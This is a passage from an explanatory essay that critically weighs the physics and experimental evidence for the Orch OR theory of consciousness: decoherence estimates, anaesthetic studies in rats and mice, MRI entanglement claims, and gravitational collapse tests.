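The number of tubulins this energy corresponds to depends on how far the mass moves. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński assume in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that every atomic nucleus in the protein shifts by about its own diameter, a few millionths of a nanometre. They calculate that a billion tubulins would then collapse in 500 milliseconds. The energy is proportional to the number of tubulins, so a collapse twenty times as fast needs twenty times as many, or 2 × 10¹⁰.

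A rough check gives a similar answer. A carbon nucleus has a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, so separating it from a copy of itself takes about *Gm*²/*r*, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where *G* is the gravitational constant. One tubulin weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon nuclei, so separating it takes about 10⁻⁴³ joules. Dividing the energy for 25 milliseconds by 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins gives 2 × 10⁻⁴³ joules per tubulin.

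It is less clear how many neurons this represents. Ma and Wang's critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness* (April 2026) puts it at a few thousand. But Hameroff and Penrose estimate that each neuron contains a billion tubulins, and by that count twenty neurons would be enough if all their tubulin took part.

### Tegmark's calculation

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly a brain's surroundings would destroy a superposition. He considered collisions with ions and water molecules, and the electrical pull of ions farther away.

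He began with a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each ion is on both sides at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A collision with another ion or a water molecule reveals an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres. One collision with any of these ions is enough to destroy the superposition, so it lasts only 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

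For microtubules, Tegmark modelled a "kink", a moving boundary where the electrical polarisation of the tubulins reverses. He took the kink to carry about a thousand elementary charges and to be in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. He left out collisions with water, because some supporters of quantum theories argue that the water nearby is orderly and belongs to the quantum system. That left the pull on the nearest ion:

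τ ≈ *a*³√(*mkT*)/(*Ngq*²*s*)

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* the ion's mass, *k* Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature, *N* the number of charges in the kink, *q* the charge of an electron, *g* Coulomb's constant, and *s* the separation between the kink's two positions.

The formula compares two amounts of momentum. The force the kink exerts on the ion differs by about *Ngq*²*s*/*a*³ between the kink's two positions, so after a time *t* the ion's momentum differs by *t* times that amount. Heat gives the ion's momentum a spread of about √(*mkT*). Once the difference exceeds this spread, the ion's motion records where the kink is, and the superposition is lost. With *a* at 26 nanometres, *s* at 24, *N* at 1,000 and a sodium ion at body temperature, the time is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which Tegmark rounds to 10⁻¹³.

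That is 250 billion times too short for a collapse at 25 milliseconds. It is also millions of times shorter than the half a microsecond a kink takes to travel along a short microtubule, so the superposition would disappear when the kink had barely moved. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it counts only the nearest ion, and about a thousand others are only slightly farther away.

Tegmark also argues more generally that even if some undiscovered part of the brain stayed in a superposition for a long time, it would lose that superposition when it communicated with neurons, which decohere constantly. This is a good objection to the idea that an experience is itself a lasting superposition. It is weaker against quantum computing in the brain, because every quantum computer loses its superposition when someone reads the answer. It is also weaker against Orch OR, which places the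 experience at the moment of collapse, when the superposition ends.

### The reply from Orch OR's supporters

Hagan and colleagues, including Hameroff, replied to Tegmark in 2002. They agreed that a neuron could not be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but said that no version of Orch OR required this. They also said that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. In their model, each tubulin is in a superposition of two slightly different shapes, and nothing travelling along the microtubule is in two places at once.

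They kept the structure of Tegmark's formula and changed its inputs. Most importantly, they reduced the separation from 24 nanometres to the size of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller. They also replaced the kink's net charge with the electric dipole of a tubulin, an arrangement of positive and negative charge whose effects partly cancel at a distance. Finally, they allowed for the surrounding fluid weakening electrical forces by a factor of 10. The superposition then lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

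Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, tested how much the decoherence time depends on the separation. When they put a separation of Tegmark's size into the new formula, the time fell to about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. They think quantum effects may play a part in consciousness, but they conclude that Orch OR's gravitational collapse is incompatible with decoherence.

Hagan and colleagues also objected that, under Tegmark's formula, superpositions become shorter-lived as the temperature falls, whereas real quantum devices usually need cold. The formula assumes that the uncertainty in the ion's position is much smaller than the ion's distance from the microtubule. Rosa and Faber show that this assumption fails near absolute zero, where a different formula applies and cooling makes superpositions last longer. At body temperature the uncertainty is less than a hundredth of a nanometre, so the assumption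 holds easily and the objection does not affect Tegmark's result.

Even the corrected time is too short by a factor of 250 to 2,500. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suggest that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules during the quantum computation, and that the gel and the microtubules order the water between them. If this kept disturbances hundreds of nanometres away, ten times as far as before, they estimate that the superposition would last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would then turn liquid to let the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell.

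| Calculation | How long the state lasts | How many times too short for 25 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 250 billion |
| Rosa and Faber, with the new formula and a separation like Tegmark's | 10⁻¹⁰ seconds | 250 million |
| Hagan and colleagues, with corrected inputs | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | 250 to 2,500 |
| Hagan and colleagues, with gel and ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds | 2.5 at most |

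The last row depends on a shield that nobody has shown to exist. Experiments have found several layers of ordered water on surfaces inside cells, but each layer is only about 0.3 nanometres thick, and the shield would have to keep out or immobilise the ions across hundreds of nanometres of a living cell.

Hagan and colleagues also suggest that the cell's supply of energy could protect the superposition, just as pumping energy into a laser keeps its light coherent at room temperature. The comparison is weak because a laser keeps an enormous number of photons in step, while a quantum computation has to preserve a particular superposition of different states, which adding energy alone does not do. Engineers use error correction to preserve it. Hagan and colleagues mention that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might allow error correction, but they do not say what would detect or correct the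 errors.

### What the corrected figure leaves out

The estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds also has problems. Hagan and colleagues point out that Tegmark's method assumes the superposition decays before anything else has time to move, and that their longer times break this assumption. They raise this as an objection to Tegmark, but they used the same method to get their own figure, so the objection applies equally to it. In 10⁻⁵ seconds a sodium ion in water drifts a couple of hundred nanometres, so many different ions would pass close to the microtubule, and each could disturb it.

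Their formula also includes the dipole of only one tubulin, while a 25-millisecond collapse needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a shared superposition. If the two branches of that superposition differ at every tubulin, an ion beside any one of them can reveal which branch is real. Under Tegmark's rule for adding up the effects of separate ions, the lifetime shrinks with the square root of the number of ions. With one ion for each tubulin, the lifetime would be about 140,000 times shorter, or less than a billionth of a second. Some shared states are less fragile, but supporters of Orch OR would have to say which kind they mean.

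The tiny separation is also harder to defend in the current version of the theory. Hameroff and Penrose now rely on the position or spin of electrons instead of changes of shape. They estimate that moving an electron by one nanometre might shift a nearby carbon nucleus by a few millionths of a nanometre. That shift is enough for the gravitational formula, but an ion outside the microtubule responds to the electron's charge, which has moved hundreds of thousands of times farther. Tegmark's formula gives a lifetime of about 10⁻⁹ seconds for one electron shifted by one nanometre, using Hagan and colleagues' values for the distance and the fluid.

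Spin avoids most of this problem. It is a quantum property that makes a particle act like a tiny magnet, and flipping it need not move any charge. But flipping it need not move any mass either, and in Orch OR gravity collapses a state only if mass is displaced. Hameroff and Penrose say that the effect of electron spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". Orch OR needs a state that displaces enough mass to collapse by gravity but interacts only weakly with the surrounding water and ions, and its supporters have not shown that tubulin has one.

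### Objections from chemistry

Hameroff and Penrose changed the states after a group of chemists tested the earlier proposal. *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013) summarises the chemists' findings. The original qubit was a tubulin switching between two shapes, with the motion of its electrons tied to a vibration of the whole protein. In 2009 the chemists reported that the switch is an irreversible chemical reaction, not a vibration. A qubit must be able to switch in either direction without leaving a trace, but an irreversible reaction leaves one.

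Reimers and colleagues also examined the proposed source of coherence. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich had predicted that if a cell kept supplying energy to a set of vibrating molecules, the energy would collect in a single shared vibration. They found that this vibration would be extremely incoherent, so it could not protect a qubit. Even its non-quantum effects would become significant only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227 degrees Celsius).

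Hameroff and Penrose reply that their calculations had always used dipoles and never needed the changes of shape. In 2014 they offered electric dipoles, electron spins and possibly nuclear spins as alternatives. They also argued that warmth does not rule out quantum effects in living things, citing evidence that plants use them to move energy during photosynthesis. This counts against the claim that heat destroys every quantum effect immediately. But photosynthesis moves energy between molecules a few nanometres apart, which is much easier than keeping billions of proteins in a shared state for 25 milliseconds.

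Reimers and colleagues objected to the new list. Its electric dipoles come from the London force, a weak attraction between molecules caused by brief fluctuations in their electrons, and a fluctuation is not a stable state that could store a bit. For the nuclear spins, Hameroff and Penrose had not said which nuclei they meant. Reimers and colleagues also note that quantum states involving the motion of electrons usually decohere within 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. The longest of these times is about 800 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

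They conclude that without a definite qubit there is no theory to test. The criticism is harsh but largely justified, because nobody can calculate how long a state lasts without knowing what the state is. It also affects how to read Hagan and colleagues' figure, which applies to the changes of shape that Orch OR has since given up.

### Faster collapses

Supporters of Orch OR have also shortened how long they need quantum states to last. According to Ma and Wang, later versions have a collapse every 10⁻⁷ seconds, which matches the frequency of vibrations that one laboratory reported in microtubules. Slow brain waves would then be "beats". If two microtubules vibrate at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second, they fall in and out of step 40 times a second, just as two slightly mistuned strings make a slow pulsing sound.

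A superposition then has to last only 1/250,000 as long, so Hagan and colleagues' corrected estimate would be more than long enough. But the gravitational formula requires 250,000 times as many tubulins, or about 5 × 10¹⁵. Ma and Wang give a figure of 10¹⁵, by their estimate about one ten-thousandth of the brain's tubulin. If each neuron has a billion tubulins, the shared state would have to extend across at least a million neurons. Sergi and colleagues say that nobody has yet proved that microtubules in different neurons are entangled, meaning that they share a single quantum state.

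Having more tubulins also shortens the state's lifetime. If the lifetime is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tubulins, 250,000 times as many would shorten it by a factor of 500. The change would still reduce the gap, but by a factor of 500 instead of 250,000.

Ma and Wang are more favourable to Orch OR than Tegmark or the chemists are. Relying partly on laboratory measurements, they consider 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds a reasonable range for how long quantum states last in microtubules, which would include the new target. However, they misreport both main calculations, giving Tegmark's separation as 10⁻¹⁸ metres and Hagan and colleagues' result as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, so their account of the physics should be read with care. They also stress that, however long quantum states last, Orch OR does not explain why a collapse should feel like anything, or why one collapse should be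 an experience of red and another of pain. They conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet convincingly meets their standards for physical feasibility, explanation of experience and testability.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

Ma and Wang also review a 2015 proposal by the physicist Matthew Fisher for a different way the brain might process quantum information. The qubits in his proposal are the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, whose spins interact only weakly with their surroundings. Six of these nuclei would sit inside a Posner molecule, a cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphate groups. The molecule might protect their quantum states for seconds, minutes or longer.

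In Fisher's account, chemical reactions leave the spins in two clusters entangled, and the clusters drift into different neurons. When the clusters bind and break up, they release calcium at the same time, which makes both neurons release their chemical signals together. This account specifies what carries the quantum states and what they do, as Reimers and colleagues had asked of Orch OR.

The evidence is mixed. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule, and later calculations suggest that the clusters are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed and their entanglement fades much sooner. One experiment on anaesthetised mice compared two forms of calcium, only one of which has a nuclear spin. The spin should have disturbed the clusters, but both forms lightened the anaesthesia equally. Different forms of lithium and xenon do affect animals differently, but Ma and Wang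 point out that other chemical mechanisms could explain this.

Even if Fisher is right, his proposal would not give Penrose what he wants, because it uses only standard quantum mechanics.

### Could a machine use the same physics?

Kurzweil's reply doesn't depend on these calculations. He says that if brains turn out to use quantum computing, engineers can build machines that use it too. This works well against a theory like Fisher's, because quantum computers already exist, though they are small and prone to error, and they follow the same laws as phosphorus nuclei. Discovering that brains use quantum computing might delay brain emulation for a long time, but it would not make it impossible.

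Discovering that the brain contains a quantum computer might not delay intelligent machines at all, because human abilities show little sign of one. The best-known task at which a large quantum computer should far outperform an ordinary one is finding the prime factors of very large numbers, and people are extremely bad at that.

The reply doesn't work in the same way against Penrose. He holds that thinking uses a non-computable collapse, which a quantum computer does not have. It follows the two standard rules, and its designers try to prevent any collapse before the calculation ends. Adding qubits would bring it no closer to what Penrose thinks a brain does, just as adding memory would not help a digital machine.

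Chalmers replies that engineers may one day use whatever physics the brain uses. This still applies, because nothing in Penrose's theory implies that only living cells could exploit a non-computable collapse. But nobody can design a device that exploits it without knowing the law of collapse, which is still missing. Chalmers's reply therefore supports the possibility of intelligent machines, but not a forecast that they will arrive by 2029 or 2045.

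### Copying a quantum state

Uploading a person raises a separate difficulty, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. To prove this no-cloning theorem, suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must act on each part of a superposition as it would on that part alone. Given an equal superposition of 0 and 1, it would therefore produce a superposition of 00 and 11. But two separate copies of the original would be a superposition of 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is a different state, so no such machine can exist.

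*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Scott Aaronson, 2013) argues that no scanner could record everything that determines what a person will do next if two things are true of the brain. Tiny events must sometimes have large effects, as when the opening of a few channels in a neuron's membrane decides whether it fires, and those events must depend on quantum details that nobody can measure without disturbing them. The argument does not require a quantum computer in the brain or a quantum state that survives for milliseconds. Aaronson treats whether brains are like this as an open scientific question.

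Decoherence does not settle that question, because it destroys superpositions without revealing the exact state of each ion. Tegmark's calculation is therefore strong evidence against Orch OR but has little bearing on Aaronson's argument.

Kurzweil's answer, that the copy doesn't have to be perfect, is convincing for memories, skills and character. These last for years while the brain's ions and molecules keep moving, so they cannot depend on its exact quantum state at one moment. An approximate copy could preserve them if a scanner could record the right features of the synapses and cells.

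An approximate copy might not make the same choices as the original, even in identical surroundings, because small differences would grow. That may be enough for someone who wants an upload to preserve their memories and character, but not for someone who wants to predict exactly what the original would have done.

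## Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics

Experiments can test Orch OR more directly than calculations, which depend on assumptions about microtubules. According to the theory, anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. If so, researchers should be able to detect these processes, observe anaesthetics disturbing them, and change how easily an animal loses consciousness by altering its microtubules. Physicists can also look for the gravitational collapse that the theory requires.

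### Light in isolated microtubules

The most direct measurements use ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows for a few nanoseconds. While excited, a tryptophan can also pass its energy to a neighbour. *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (Kalra, Benny and colleagues, 2023) measured how far that energy travels. Penrose and Hameroff co-authored the paper.

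The researchers attached a dye to some of the tubulin before assembling it into microtubules. The dye takes energy from excited tryptophans close to it, which ends their glow early. If the energy never moved, each dye molecule would affect only its immediate neighbours, but if it travels, a little dye shortens the glow of many tryptophans. By varying the amount of dye and timing the glow, Kalra and colleagues calculated *D*, a measure of how fast the energy spreads. Energy that hops at random over a surface for a time *t* typically covers a distance

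*L* = √(4*Dt*)

They found *D* to be 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ square centimetres per second and *L* to be 6.6 nanometres, roughly the size of one tubulin. Diffusing that distance takes about 3.5 nanoseconds. In loose tubulin the distance was only 4 nanometres. The anaesthetic etomidate reduced the distance in microtubules to 5.6 nanometres, and the anaesthetic gas isoflurane reduced it to 5.8.

The standard theory of energy hopping between molecules predicted a distance of only about 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang take the difference as a sign of quantum coherence, but Kalra and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation, that some of the amino acids are too close together for the theory's approximations to hold. They also describe their own distance figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The comparison between microtubules with and without anaesthetic is more reliable than that estimate, but it shows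 only that the drugs shorten the distance energy travels by about 15 per cent in a test tube. Kalra and colleagues think the drugs do this by changing how strongly the surrounding material weakens electrical forces.

*Self-referential processing as the biological switch* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds. But an excitation can last that long without ever being in a superposition, if it passes from molecule to molecule and is on only one at a time. Even a superposition that lasted 5 nanoseconds would be 5 million times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the original version of Orch OR, and 20 times too short for the later version.

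### Superradiance

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, looked for a collective effect. In superradiance, many molecules share an excitation and emit its light faster than one molecule could alone. The researchers calculated that tryptophans in large microtubule structures could do this, and then measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample emits again:

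yield = Γ/(Γ + Γₙ)

Here Γ is the rate at which the sample emits light and Γₙ the rate at which it loses the energy in other ways, mostly as heat. The yield for tryptophan was 12.4 per cent in solution, 10.6 per cent in loose tubulin and about 17.6 per cent in microtubules.

Superradiance increases the yield by raising Γ, but a fall in Γₙ would also increase it. Raising the yield from 10.6 to 17.6 per cent requires either an 80 per cent rise in Γ or a 44 per cent fall in Γₙ. Timing the glow would help to distinguish the two, because the glow should become about 8 per cent shorter in the first case and 66 per cent longer in the second. Babcock and colleagues did not time it, and they warn that tryptophan's glow fades in too complicated a way to give a reliable value of Γ. They think a fall in Γₙ is unlikely because building tryptophan into tubulin had lowered the yield, which is a reasonable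 but indirect argument.

They calculated time scales ranging from hundreds of femtoseconds (10⁻¹³ seconds) for the brightest states to tens of seconds for the darkest. Tens of seconds would be more than enough for Orch OR, but that figure counts only energy lost as light. By the researchers' own numbers, a tryptophan loses energy in other ways seven times as fast as it emits light, so a dark state would lose its energy within nanoseconds.

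Disorder also weakens the bright states. In a perfectly regular model of a centriole, a bundle of microtubules that helps organise cell division, the brightest state emits about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan. Disorder comparable to thermal energy at room temperature reduces this to about 20 times. The predicted yield hardly changes, so measuring it reveals little about the strength of the superradiance.

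None of this is quantum computation. Babcock and colleagues model one excitation shared among *n* tryptophans. Describing its state takes *n* amplitudes, whereas describing *n* qubits can require 2^*n*. The longest centriole they modelled had 112,320 tryptophans, and an ordinary computer could handle that many amplitudes. Neither group showed a microtubule storing a bit, operating on it or passing the result to a neuron. Sharing an excitation also does not displace the mass that Penrose's theory requires for a gravitational collapse.

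Another difficulty is that the brain's warmth cannot supply these ultraviolet photons, each of which carries more than 160 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature. Living cells do emit very faint light, but Kalra and colleagues think it unlikely that organisms use tubulin to harvest light. More generally, *What is quantum biology?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether useful quantum effects occur in living things over distances of more than a few nanometres.

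According to Ma and Wang, Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reports that microtubules vibrate at many frequencies and that altering these vibrations in cultured neurons changes when the neurons fire. Ma and Wang consider this important support for the idea that such vibrations matter to working neurons. But they say that other researchers still have to confirm the effect and show that it meets the quantum conditions Orch OR requires. A resonance need not be quantum, since ordinary objects such as wine glasses also resonate.

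### Eight rats

Orch OR's supporters predict that a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay the effect of an anaesthetic. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, using a cancer drug that reaches the brain. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and repeatedly turned each rat on its back. They counted a rat as unconscious when it failed to get back on all four paws within 30 seconds. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

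After receiving epothilone B, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose this righting reflex (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight rats took longer on average. Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of the measurements, was 1.9, which is very large, but *d* is a poor guide here. When the researchers left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to 13–43 seconds, yet *d* rose to 5.4 because the remaining measurements were more alike.

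The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. Every rat had its sessions without epothilone B first, so anything that changed over the following weeks could also explain the delay. Rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane, and four other rats that never received epothilone B also became slower to lose the reflex. In their last sessions before a break, they took 69 seconds longer to lose it than in their first, the same delay that the researchers attribute to epothilone B.

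Khan and colleagues reply that before the drug, the main group had been losing the reflex 1.3 seconds sooner each day. They estimate from closely spaced sessions that tolerance might add 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which is less than the 69-second delay. But the confidence interval for that daily change runs from −10.5 to +14.5 seconds, and its upper end would add 232 seconds over the same period. After the injection, the delay grew by 4.5 seconds a day, and it grew at the same rate in the untreated rats after their break. This looks more like tolerance than the effect of a single dose. Similar rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a much better comparison.

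Even if the drug did cause the delay, the explanation need not be quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport the materials that synapses need, so a drug that changes microtubules can change how neurons communicate. Interventions that don't target microtubules can also slow induction. *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice deprived of microglia, the brain's immune cells, take longer to become anaesthetised and wake sooner.

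Anaesthetics can also disturb microtubules through ordinary chemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes experiments in which anaesthetics caused more phosphate groups to attach to tau, a protein that helps stabilise microtubules.

### The study in mice

Ma and Wang write that a later study "broadly replicated and extended" the rat result. In that study, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), Li, You and colleagues gave mice one of four drugs for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane concentration in small steps to find the level at which half the mice lost the righting reflex. In a separate test, they timed how long mice took to lose it at a fixed concentration of 1.2 per cent.

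| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed (with saline instead) | Time to lose the reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% (0.97%) | No significant change |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% (0.98%) | No significant change |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% (0.98%) | Shorter |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16% (0.97%) | Longer |

Epothilone D, the closest relative of the drug used in rats, made the mice more sensitive to isoflurane, the opposite of the prediction. It also tended to shorten the time they took to lose consciousness. Paclitaxel shifted the dose in the predicted direction, but only by about 7 per cent. The two stabilisers therefore had opposite effects, and one of them had almost the same effect as a drug that breaks microtubules down.

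"Broadly replicated" is a misleading description of these results. The study does not refute the finding in rats either, because the mice received repeated doses of a different epothilone. It is fair to draw the study's more modest conclusion that drugs affecting microtubules can alter sensitivity to isoflurane, but it is less clear whether they do so through microtubules in the brain. Vinblastine had one of the largest effects although little of it gets into the brain, and morphine acts mainly on opioid receptors. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that plain saline was not the best comparison for drugs dissolved in other substances.

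There is even less evidence from patients. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier study of women having surgery for breast cancer, some of whom had taken taxanes, the family of drugs that includes paclitaxel. The women who had taken taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision and needed more opioid painkillers than the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or in the amount of anaesthetic they received.

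### The receptors in the cell membrane

Most researchers look for isoflurane's main action in the neuron's membrane. GABA is a chemical signal that makes neurons less likely to fire by opening membrane channels called GABA-A receptors. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026) describes isoflurane as acting mainly on these receptors. Isoflurane increases the current that GABA produces and makes the inhibition last longer, which is a straightforward reason for a brain to become less responsive.

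Genetic changes allow a more specific test than a cancer drug does. Mice with the N265M mutation, which changes a single amino acid in one part of the GABA-A receptor, resist certain anaesthetics even though their tubulin is normal. If anaesthetics worked only through microtubules, changing this membrane receptor should make no difference.

The evidence is less clear for isoflurane. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, put normal and altered receptors into cells and measured the currents. Isoflurane still increased the current through the altered receptors, but by less than through the normal ones. A mouse with this mutation therefore keeps part of its normal response to isoflurane, so if the drug still anaesthetises it, that does not prove that other targets are responsible.

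Anaesthetics probably have other targets. In *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012) report that whole-animal experiments have not supported GABA-A and NMDA receptors as the only targets. They studied mice with a defect in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, because similar defects make worms and children unusually sensitive to anaesthetic gases. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues (2025) add another target, a channel that releases calcium inside the cell. Microtubules could also be a target, but that would not make them the site of consciousness.

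### Wiest's case for the theory

In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025), the neuroscientist Michael Wiest argues that a list of targets doesn't fully explain how anaesthetic gases work. He points out that a gas is generally more potent the better it dissolves in olive oil. This relationship, called the Meyer-Overton correlation, holds over several orders of magnitude. The effects of different gases also add up. Half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane together have the effect of a full dose, although isoflurane acts strongly on GABA-A receptors and cyclopropane hardly does. Wiest thinks these facts suggest one main target, and he proposes microtubules. He cites a computer model in which the gases' binding to tubulin predicts their potency.

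These results are hard to explain if anaesthesia depends on a single membrane receptor, but they aren't specific to microtubules. Many proteins have oily pockets, and a gas that dissolves well in oil should enter all of them more readily. The doses of two gases could also add up if the gases quieted the same networks by different routes. Kalra and colleagues modelled the binding of etomidate and isoflurane to tubulin and found sixteen possible sites, with weak to moderate binding and no clear preference for any of them.

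Wiest relies partly on the rat study, which came from his own laboratory and lists him as an author. He discloses this and grants that GABA-A receptors contribute to isoflurane's effect. But he infers from a delay in a reflex that isoflurane acts on microtubules, and from that action that an entangled quantum state spans many neurons. He bases the second inference largely on rejecting classical explanations, such as changes at synapses, for which he sees no current support. A lack of evidence for one classical explanation is not evidence for a quantum one, and nobody measured a quantum state in the rats.

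He also notes that anaesthetic gases stop the movement of plants and single-celled organisms, which have microtubules but no neurons. He thinks this connects human consciousness with something older in living things. But the gases could equally be interfering with basic cell functions, in which case their effect on a cell would be weak evidence about consciousness.

### A signal in time with the heart

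Wiest's most direct evidence for a quantum state in living people comes from brain scans by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez (2022). Magnetic resonance imaging normally detects the combined magnetism of hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water. Kerskens and López Pérez used a scanning sequence meant to suppress that signal and leave only effects involving several nuclear spins together. In awake volunteers, they found small bursts of signal in time with the heartbeat.

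They borrowed their interpretation from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. If an unknown process can entangle two known quantum systems, it cannot be purely classical. They took the bursts as a sign that hydrogen spins had become entangled, and so concluded that some process in the brain must be quantum. Wiest adds that the signal depended on whether the volunteers were awake, and that its quality correlated with their short-term memory.

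The conclusion follows only if the spins were entangled. Ma and Wang, summarising the dispute, report a critic's objection that the heartbeat makes the brain pulsate and changes its blood flow, and that either could produce such a signal without entanglement. Signals involving several spins also occur in ordinary liquids, and small changes to the scanning sequence can create or remove them. Kerskens and López Pérez reply that they controlled for these effects, and have called for tests at several centres. By April 2026 nobody had published an independent replication.

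Wiest says that the critic offered no classical explanation of the signal, but pulsation and blood flow are one, though nobody has shown that it is correct. Sleep changes the heartbeat and circulation as well as consciousness, so the fading of the signal during sleep does not show which of these it depends on. Scanning a container of liquid that pulsates like a brain would be a useful check. Even a confirmed result would concern hydrogen nuclei and would not show that microtubules were involved.

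### The search under Gran Sasso

Orch OR also needs gravity to collapse superpositions. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed nearly the same formula for the collapse time as Penrose, along with an equation for how the collapse happens. In his version, collapse is random and gives every particle tiny kicks all the time, whether or not anyone has prepared a superposition. These kicks make charged particles emit radiation.

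Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock above blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They surrounded a germanium detector with 62 kilograms of very pure copper, shielded it with more copper and lead, and collected data for about 62 days. They counted 576 events in the energy range they analysed, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity, but did not regard the difference as a sign of collapse.

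The amount of radiation depends on *R*₀, the distance over which a particle's mass is effectively spread. With point-like particles the gravitational energy would be infinite, and every superposition would collapse at once. For this apparatus, the expected number of events is

*N* = (1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ cubic metres)/*R*₀³

Penrose suggested using the actual quantum spread of each particle, which for a nucleus in the cold germanium crystal is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. The formula then gives about 144,000 events, so the data exclude this value decisively. Donadi and colleagues concluded that *R*₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, eleven times larger. A search with the XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised the limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, as Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) report in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*

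Diósi co-wrote that paper, which carefully limits its claims about what the experiment excluded. The radiation follows from Diósi's equation, but Penrose proposed only how long a superposition should last and gave no equation for how it collapses. His formula by itself predicts no radiation, so the experiment did not test it. Other equations could give the same collapse time with much weaker kicks at high frequencies. Curceanu and colleagues add that anyone who proposes such an equation must make definite predictions that other experiments can check.

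Penrose needs a different equation in any case, one in which the outcome is not random, but he has not yet supplied it.

A version of Orch OR that used Diósi's equation would be in serious difficulty. If a nucleus of mass *m* shifts by a distance *d* much smaller than *R*₀, the gravitational energy is roughly

*E* ≈ *Gm*²*d*²/(20*R*₀³)

The estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins for a 25-millisecond collapse assumes a shift of about one nuclear diameter, with the mass no more spread out than the nucleus. At the Gran Sasso limit, the energy per nucleus is tens of trillions of times smaller, so the collapse would need about 10²⁴ tubulins, roughly a hundred thousand times Ma and Wang's estimate for a brain. A bigger shift would increase the energy, but Hagan and colleagues relied on the tiny shift to make the superposition last.

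A direct test of Penrose's formula would require putting a fairly heavy object in two places at once and measuring how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and others proposed using a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. Donadi and colleagues note that the molecules physicists have used in such experiments weigh only about 10⁻²³ kilograms, so a direct test is still far off.

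### Tests proposed in 2026

Measuring decoherence in a microtubule would be easier, and Justin Echternach, an independent researcher, argues that it should come first. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) also proposes testing whether anaesthetics weaken the collective glow of tryptophans, and whether this effect disappears when the tryptophans are altered. According to Echternach, the main open question in two recent reviews is whether classical optics can explain the signals already measured.

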